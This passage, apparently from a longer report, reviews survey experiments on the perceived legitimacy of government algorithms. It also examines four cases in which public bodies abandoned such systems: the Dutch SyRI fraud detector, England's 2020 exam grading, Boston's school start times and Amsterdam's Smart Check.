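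Appeals, information about the algorithm, higher accuracy and lower cost all made people more likely to choose a system and to regard it as fair. Participants generally wanted more human involvement, but it affected their choices much less than accuracy or cost did. However, when officials had a lot of discretion over parking permits, participants preferred a system in which the human share of the decision was only 25%. Perhaps they worried about favouritism, although the experiment did not test this. It is also unclear how participants understood a 25% human share.

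Horvath and colleagues expected human involvement to make people more tolerant of a system's other faults, but found little evidence that it did. People were somewhat more tolerant of expensive parking systems with a large human role, but only where officials had little discretion. A council that adds a caseworker to an inaccurate model, or to one without appeals, should therefore not expect residents to become more tolerant of those faults. An appeal procedure seems a better way to gain acceptance and a more useful safeguard for refused applicants.

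Haim and Yogev (2025), in *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, found similar support for safeguards for individuals. They asked 1,213 American adults to evaluate five proposals for government algorithms, which varied in nine ways. Participants found the use of an algorithm more acceptable if the people affected received notice, an explanation of the decision and the option of a hearing, and if humans were involved in the decision. Accuracy most influenced whether participants thought a system was efficient, while the policy area most influenced whether they thought it was fair or acceptable.

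*AI in the Public Eye* reports an experiment by Finnish researchers on an algorithm that helps to assess what families need in child welfare services. The experiment varied human involvement and disclosure about the algorithm, and each considerably improved perceived legitimacy among the 932 civil servants who took part. The researchers expected citizens to value disclosure even more, but to be more reluctant to leave decisions to an algorithm. In a later comparison of 3,245 citizens with 842 senior administrators, transparency and human discretion again increased perceived legitimacy.

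In *LEGIT OR NOT?*, a master's thesis on local government in the Netherlands, Sanchez Velez (2025) found that people regarded algorithmic decisions as less legitimate when the task was complex and when humans did not oversee them. The study had only 164 participants, so it adds little evidence on its own, but its findings are consistent with the German experiment on the Union's budget.

### Why the results seem to clash

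These findings are hard to combine into one picture of public opinion. Participants in the budget experiment disliked an algorithm that decided alone, and Americans wanted explanations and hearings. Participants in the burglary study, however, accepted an opaque algorithm if it predicted enough burglaries. Yet a German survey suggests that people hardly care how well an algorithm performs.

*Algorithms in the public sector. Why context matters* (Wenzelburger, König and colleagues, 2022) appears to use the same survey as the study of burglary and skin cancer algorithms, with 2,661 participants and the same two groups of detection rates. It measures people's general support for using such algorithms, on a scale from 0 to 1, instead of their choices between packages. People who had seen algorithms with detection rates of about 90% were only about 0.03 more supportive than those who had seen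 rates of about 10%.

The difference probably comes from which detection rates people could compare. People who see two algorithms side by side can tell that 15% is better than 5%, but people who have seen only rates around 10% have no way of knowing whether that is good or bad. The conjoint choices support this explanation, because people who saw the low detection rates were no more likely to reject the algorithms than people who saw the high ones.

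Other attitudes were more closely linked to support. On the same scale, support was 0.11 to 0.17 higher among people with complete trust in the institutions responsible than among those with no trust, and 0.17 to 0.19 higher among people who gave security or health the highest importance than among those who gave it the lowest. It was 0.40 to 0.61 lower among the most technophobic people than among the least. The detection rates people saw were assigned at random, but their attitudes were not, so these correlations do not show that a council could raise support by becoming more trusted. People who trust the police may simply approve of most things the police do.

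Residents of the constructed city would probably be more like the participants in this analysis than like people choosing between packages. They would hear about one housing model and one 20% fall, and few would know whether a good system should have produced a fall of 10% or 40%. Many would presumably support the model because they trusted the council, or oppose it because they disliked computers. If so, the model's perceived legitimacy would depend only loosely on its process or results. Wenzelburger and colleagues point out that people may support an algorithm that neglects public values, or reject a well-designed one for reasons unrelated to its design.

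The experiments also used different comparisons. Starke and Lünich compared an algorithm with politicians, without giving performance figures for either. König and colleagues mostly compared algorithms with each other, so their results show which algorithm people prefer, but not whether they would prefer a human official. Their own explanation for the disagreement is that the level of decision matters. People may want strong accountability, or no algorithm at all, for decisions about a whole continent's budget, but care more about performance when the police are planning patrols.

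A person could consistently hold most of these seemingly conflicting opinions. She might want elected politicians to decide on the budget, let the police use software to plan patrols, prefer whichever software predicts more burglaries, and expect a hearing if software rejected her visa application. The housing model shares features with all these cases. Allocating flats is a routine administrative task, but the council's goal is a political choice and each decision has serious consequences for the applicant. None of the experiments directly shows which of these features would matter most to residents.

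"Transparency" also means different things in different studies. In the burglary study it meant that the police or outside experts knew something about the algorithm, and in the British permit experiment it meant that anyone could ask for information about it. An explanation that a refused applicant could use to challenge a decision is different from both. The weak preference for audits over basic insight therefore does not contradict the American support for explanations and hearings. People may care little about how good an audit is if they never see it, but still want an explanation when a decision is about them.

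### An experiment on goals, reasons and results

Several of these studies varied something related to input, throughput and output, but not quite what the dispute over the housing model requires.

| Study | Input | Throughput | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starke and Lünich | Politicians, an algorithm or both decide | No separate change | Same budget throughout |
| König and colleagues | Stakeholders give opinions or consent | Police insight or expert tests | Detection rate |
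| Strebel and colleagues | Elected members, delegates or experts | Public negotiations or only public decisions | Budget overrun |
| Horvath and colleagues | No vote or consultation | Appeals and information on request | Accuracy |
| Haim and Yogev | Stakeholder engagement | Explanations, notice and hearings | Accuracy |

A better test would independently vary whether citizens or their representatives voted on the goals, whether affected people got reasons, and how good the results were. No published experiment appears to have done this for a public algorithm. The study of transport commissions has a similar design, but it concerned human decision-makers and varied who sat on a commission rather than who chose its goals. Researchers have separately studied how officials' reasons affect opinions about decisions on refugees, daycare places and university admissions.

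The text could describe the housing case in eight versions (2 × 2 × 2). In half of them, the council votes on the goal after a public debate, and in the other half the housing office and its software supplier set the same goal themselves. Refused applicants get either a refusal with no explanation or a letter that says what change in their file would have got them a flat. Nights of homelessness either fall by 20% or stay the same, and an independent statistics office confirms the figure. All eight versions should say that nobody can fully explain how the model weighs the data, so that participants don't make their own assumptions about this.

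A ninth version, in which caseworkers use a published points system, would show whether people object to the model itself. The researchers should also ask separately whether citizens had a say in the goal, whether applicants received a usable reason and whether the policy worked. The budget experiment suggests a real risk that people will not judge these three things separately. The researchers would see this if the vote changed the answers about reasons, or if the results changed the answers about the vote.

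The most useful evidence would come from how the features interact. Suppose 40% of people want to keep the model when there are neither reasons nor better results, and 50% when applicants receive only reasons. Suppose also that the 20% fall raises support from 50% to 65% when applicants receive reasons. If the fall has the same effect without reasons, support will rise from 40% to 55%. That is more than reasons achieve alone, so in people's eyes the better results will have made up for the missing reasons. If support rises only to 43%, the lack of reasons will have removed most of the support that better results would otherwise have gained, as Schmidt's theory would suggest.

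The vote could also make people mind not being given a reason either less or more. If they minded it less because their representatives chose the goal, that would support the view that citizens care mainly about controlling the ends. The argument from Christiano's publicity principle suggests they would mind it more, though the principle could be right even if nobody reacted that way.

Detecting such effects requires many participants. Suppose each participant reads one version and answers on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1. Researchers would need about 800 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 between people who did and did not read about reasons. They would need about 3,100 to detect whether reading about reasons changes the effect of the results by 0.2, because they would be comparing two differences, each with its own margin of error. The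 experiment on the Union's budget had 572 participants.

The choice of participants matters too. Most people in a national sample have never applied for emergency housing and would judge the model as taxpayers or sympathetic neighbours. Researchers could ask half of them to imagine being the refused applicant, but this is a poor substitute for actually being refused. It would be better to recruit several hundred recent applicants for social housing and analyse their answers separately, because the 9,000 applicants without a flat could strongly oppose a model that most other residents were happy with.

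The researchers could survey the same participants again a few weeks later, after telling them that nights of homelessness had risen by 15% in the model's third year. If support fell less among those who had read about the letters to applicants, that would be evidence that giving reasons helps a public system keep support through a bad year.

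## Four public algorithms whose goals, process and results came apart

Participants in the survey experiments lost nothing if an algorithm went wrong. Much more was at stake for benefit claimants in the Netherlands, school leavers in England and parents in Boston, where public bodies used algorithms to look for fraud, award grades and set school hours, respectively. In each case, the authorities had some democratic backing for the goal but gave up the algorithm.

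### SyRI

The Dutch fraud-detection system SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) is the closest test of whether a legislature's mandate can make an opaque process legitimate. Parliament authorised the system by statute from January 2014, after little debate. When municipalities, the tax authority or certain other agencies asked, the social affairs minister could link their records and produce "risk reports" naming people who seemed worth investigating for benefit fraud, tax fraud or breaches of labour law. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, housing, property and past penalties.

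A coalition of civil society groups sued. The Hague District Court (2020) ruled in February that the SyRI law violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, and declared that the legislation had no binding effect.

The court accepted SyRI's goal. The government estimated welfare fraud alone at between half a billion and one billion euros, a figure the claimants did not contest, and the court agreed that there was a pressing social need to act. It also found that the law stated its purposes specifically enough. But it objected that the use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable".

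The government would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, even to the court, because people who knew them could change their behaviour. It described the system as a simple decision tree that compared existing files. Each indicator carried points, with more for rarer ones, and a total above a fixed cut-off produced a potential hit. But the judges could not check how the tree worked, whether anyone had validated it, or whether the government had described it correctly.

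In the court's view, someone named in a risk report could hardly defend himself against it, and someone the system had cleared could not tell whether it had handled his data properly. Neither would necessarily know that SyRI had processed his data, because the law did not require anyone to notify him. Reports could stay in a register for two years, and people could ask to see it. Secrecy could also hide discrimination. The government had used SyRI only in "problem districts", and the court saw a risk that it would make biased links to low income or an immigrant background. Officials checked for false positives, but this did not satisfy the judges because the final selection was also secret.

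The court held that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life, even though no agency could punish anyone based on it alone. This weakens the suggestion that an opaque model needs little justification if it only selects people for investigation.

The judgment leaves some room for the view that institutions can make up for opacity. The court objected to the lack of insight into the model "without further legal safeguards to compensate", so a secret model with strong outside supervision might have survived. SyRI had no such supervision. No independent body reviewed a whole project before it began, and the steering group that advised the minister consisted of agencies with an interest in catching fraud.

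The claimants said that SyRI's projects had achieved nothing, but the court did not settle this, because the Convention does not require a state to prove in advance that such a measure works. The Correspondent's *An algorithm was taken to court and it lost* reports that the system picked out 1,263 suspicious addresses in Rotterdam, but not how many of them involved fraud. The case therefore does not show how a court would judge a secret system that had clearly recovered large sums.

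Rotterdam and several other municipalities had already stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit, according to Privacy First, one of the claimants. The government did not appeal. Zuiderveen Borgesius and Van Bekkum (2021), in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, caution that the ruling is limited to the circumstances of the case and offers little guidance on automated fraud detection in general.

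It matters a great deal for the housing council that SyRI was opaque because the government kept it secret. If it really was a simple decision tree, the government could have ended the opacity by publishing it. The judgment cites advice from the Dutch Council of State that an agency cannot properly justify decisions based partly on a self-learning system whose links nobody understands. But the judges assumed that SyRI was not using such methods at the time, so they did not have to decide what the law requires when disclosing a system would not explain it.

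### England's exam grades in 2020

England's exams regulator, Ofqual, was much more open than the Dutch government, and its model lasted less than a week.

In March 2020, ministers cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. The education secretary directed Ofqual to take into account a policy that grades should reflect students' performance as fairly as possible. The government also wanted the distribution of grades to be similar to that of other years. These aims can conflict, because giving a student the grade they deserve may change that distribution.

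Ofqual consulted the public on its plans in April and received 12,623 responses. In Ofqual's *Exceptional arrangements for exam grading and assessment in 2020* (2020), 89% of respondents supported the aims of the statistical model. A smaller majority, 54%, agreed that the model should give more weight to a school's past results than to the grades its teachers submitted, while 33% disagreed. Some respondents said that fair outcomes mattered more than a simple and transparent method. Ofqual agreed and moved transparency to the bottom of its list of aims "so as to not overstate its importance".

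Teachers gave each student a grade for each subject and ranked the students. The model predicted how many of each grade a school would have earned in that subject, using the school's earlier results and adjusting for how this year's students had done in previous exams. Exam boards then gave out the predicted grades by rank. Suppose a school entered 20 students for chemistry, and the model predicted one A, four Bs and 15 lower grades. If the teachers had given four students an A, the student ranked first got an A and the next three got Bs.

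The student ranked second could follow this reasoning, but she objected to it because her grade depended on how other students at her school had done in earlier years. Respondents had warned Ofqual about students like her. Ofqual accepted that a highly statistical model could not reflect the possibility that an individual would do better than predicted, and pointed to the exams it planned for the autumn.

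There was a serious case for the model. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), using the teachers' grades would have raised the share of A* grades at A level from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year. Some schools had also graded more optimistically than others, which would have given their students an unfair advantage. Ofqual found no evidence that the calculated grades introduced bias against any social group. When it tried the method on 2019 results, more than 90% of predictions were accurate to within one grade in 51 of the 55 A-level subjects tested.

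However, a student can lose a university place over an error of one grade, so this standard was much better for judging the system than for reassuring the people in it. It was also impossible to check whether a particular student's grade was right, because the student had never sat the exam. The housing model's estimates have the same weakness.

When students received their A-level results on 13 August 2020, almost 40% of teachers' assessments in England had been lowered by at least one grade (Research Live, *Statistics body calls for exam results review*). By 18 August, AOL's *Statistical models used to award exam results to be reviewed* (2020) described the models as the method "originally" used. Ofqual had the exam boards reissue the results, and students kept the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. The official explanation, given in *Grading gaps in summer 2020* (Noden,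 Rutherford and colleagues, 2021), is that calculated grades "did not command public confidence".

The consultation had not prepared people for this, partly because of its timing. Ofqual issued a short film and a factsheet beforehand but published the precise method only on results day. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, a review of the models used across the United Kingdom, reports that regulators waited because they had little time, did not want to make students anxious, and worried about how the information would affect the grades that schools submitted. People who answered in April had therefore approved some aims and a general approach without being able to work out how the method would affect them.

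The review also found that regulators had mostly tested whether people accepted how grades were calculated, and had paid less attention to the effects on individuals. They did little to check individual results before releasing them because they expected appeals to deal with any problems. But Ofqual's *Analysis of consultation responses* (2020) shows that one of these appeals was available only if the standardisation had used wrong data. The student ranked second in chemistry, like the housing applicant whose eviction was real, had no wrong data to point to.

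It is unclear whether earlier publication would have saved the grades. Regulators in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland used different models and also lost public confidence. The Office for Statistics Regulation thinks the novelty of the task, the short time available and the importance of the grades would have made it extremely difficult for any model to win that confidence. It also thinks a key cause of the anger was the belief that poorer students had lost out. The regulators' figures showed that the gaps between groups had not widened, but this did not persuade people who had just seen their own results.

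### Boston's school start times

In Boston, the district had agreed on its priorities in advance and the forecasts were impressive, but families rejected the plan before it took effect.

The existing start times dated mostly from 1990. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, describe the model they built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for the district. They found that 74% of high school students started before 8 a.m., despite medical evidence that early starts harm teenagers, and that elementary schools tended to start later in richer neighbourhoods. The district began asking people about their broad values in 2016 and drew four objectives from the answers: have more high school students start after 8 a.m., have fewer elementary pupils finish after 4 p.m., give priority to schools with many pupils with special needs, and put any money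 saved on buses into classrooms.

In December 2017 the Boston School Committee, whose members the mayor appoints, voted unanimously to optimise future start times for these objectives. This was fairly close to ends-only control, although the district also chose among several schedules that the model produced. The designers predicted that the share of high school students starting before 8 a.m. would fall from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4 p.m. from 33% to 15%.

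The gains also looked fair. In *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019), the law professor Ellen Goodman reports that about 54% of students in each major racial and ethnic group would have started between 8 and 9 a.m., the most popular time. Under the old schedule, this was the most common start time only for white students, just 39% of whom had it.

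The new schedule changed 84% of start times. Some elementary schools moved from 9:30 to 7:15, and some families faced three different bus schedules. More than 8,000 people signed a petition, and parents brought signs such as "Students are not widgets" to a committee meeting. The MIT team noticed that most critics came from wealthier parts of the city, but civil rights groups also opposed the plan, because poorer households have less freedom to rearrange their days. The district delayed the new times and then dropped them.

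INFORMS's *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies* notes that the start times did not change, but the committee had approved a policy setting measurable objectives for future start times. People can agree that teenagers need more sleep without agreeing that a six-year-old should start school at 7:15. None of the four objectives penalised disruption, so the model did not limit it. The district had consulted about 10,000 students, relatives and staff, but according to Goodman it had not made clear how the changes would affect their schedules. As in England, people seem to have discovered what they objected to only when they saw the results.

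This is partly a failure of input, because the objectives left out something families cared about, and partly a failure of throughput, because the consultation did not reveal it. Goodman thinks the district should have let people try an early version of the model and see what each change would make worse. They might then have chosen more stability, even though the schedule would have been less equal. She also points out that the district had not asked for a tool that would let dissatisfied families question their school's new time or propose another.

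The designers published their method, but no one could have given a parent a short answer about why her daughter's school had to start at 7:15, because the time depended on how the school's buses fitted in with those of the other 124 schools. An expert could have rerun the model with the school starting at 8:15 and shown her how many more buses the city would need. That would have been a usable reason, and more of an explanation than the housing applicant can get about her 18 nights.

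It might not have been enough. Joichi Ito, then a professor at MIT, thought people would have agreed that the schedule was better on the whole if they had understood its goals. But the parent might agree with that and still object, since the benefits went largely to other people's children. Any schedule would have met some opposition, because families disagreed about the best start time even within a single school, according to the district's survey.

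### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam intended Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate, to be fairer than its predecessors. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published a detailed account of it in 2025. The city chose a type of model that people could inspect, tested it for bias and sought outside advice. It also consulted a council that represents welfare recipients. The council opposed the project, but the city still piloted it on real applications.

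In the pilot, the model was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. It also wrongly flagged some groups more often than others, even though the developers had corrected an earlier bias. The city then abandoned the model.

Of the four systems, Smart Check had the most careful process and the clearest failure of results. This fits Schmidt's claim that good throughput cannot make up for bad output. But the process did help end the project, because the tests and the pilot exposed the model's faults before the city relied on it for every application. The safeguards did less to give welfare recipients any power. The city carried on after their council objected to the project in principle, and stopped because the results were poor.

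### How the four compare

The scores below are rough judgements. They apply to each system as it stood when the authorities gave it up.

| System | Input | Throughput | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI | High: a statute | Low: secret model, no duty to notify people | Unknown: the court did not decide whether it worked |
| Exam grades | Medium: an elected minister's direction | Medium: wide consultation, late publication, narrow appeals | Mixed: national standards held, individual grades uncheckable |
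| Boston start times | Medium: an appointed committee's vote | Medium: wide consultation, no way to challenge a time | Good forecasts, with severe disruption for some families |
| Smart Check | Medium: an elected city government's decision | High: inspectable model, bias tests, consultation | Low: no better than caseworkers, and biased |

No row combines high input, low throughput and clearly good output, the combination the housing council claims to have. SyRI comes closest, but nobody established that it worked. The cases show that a mandate did not protect a secret process in court, and that wide consultation did not protect exam grades or start times when people disliked the results. They do not show whether proven good results could have protected an opaque model.

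The four cases are also a poor guide to how often such systems fail, because this section includes only systems that ended badly. Suppose a country has 100 opaque systems and 900 open ones, and withdraws 10 of the opaque ones and 90 of the open ones. The failure rate is 10% for both, so opacity makes no difference to it. Someone who studied only the 10 opaque failures could still write a convincing account of each that blamed opacity.

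The causes are hard to separate even within a single case. England's students objected to the model during a pandemic, days before they had to settle their university places. Boston's parents objected to an algorithm, to a large change and to getting nine months' notice of it. The court found SyRI too opaque, but also criticised how much data it could use and the lack of independent review.

None of the four algorithms was clearly opaque in the strict sense of being too complex for anyone to follow. The Dutch government withheld SyRI's model, Ofqual and the Boston team published theirs, and Amsterdam deliberately chose one that people could inspect. If people reject systems that experts can explain, they will probably be no more patient with one that nobody can explain. This is an inference from the four cases, none of which tested it.

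### The bus routes that Boston kept

A better test would be an opaque public system that people still accept because it works well. Such systems may be hard to find even if they are common, since people rarely sue over, protest against or review something they are content with. Boston's bus routes are a useful partial example because the same MIT team produced them in the same year as the start times.

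According to Bertsimas and colleagues, the district's earlier manual plan needed 650 buses and their algorithm's plan needed only 530. The district cautiously removed only 50 buses in the first year, which saved almost $5 million. The average journey stayed at about 23 minutes. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* reports that the district used the algorithm for a second year, and Goodman confirms that it kept the new routes when it gave up the new start times.

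The algorithm is hard to follow in practice. It assigns pupils to stops, builds several sets of routes for each school, and chooses the combination that lets buses serve as many schools as possible, one after another. In Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses* (2019), one of the algorithm's designers says that even the most powerful computers cannot find a perfect solution for a district the size of Boston. Nobody can therefore show that a particular child's route belongs to the best possible plan, and the district judges the routes largely by cost, safety and travel time.

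This gives some support to the view that results can be enough, but the routes differ from the housing model in ways that make them easier to accept. The designers published their method and made the software available, so experts can examine how it works. Parents can see where the bus stops and how long the journey takes. Route managers still deal with drivers, schools and families, and another designer called the managers' work invaluable. A slightly longer walk to the stop is also a much smaller loss than a refused flat, so on Scharpf's principle the routes need less justification.

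Comparing the routes with the start times is more informative than looking at the routes alone, because the city, the designers and the general method were the same, and families understood the mathematics behind the routes no better than that behind the new schedule. The routes saved money without changing the average journey, but under the schedule some parents would have had to get young children to school more than two hours earlier.
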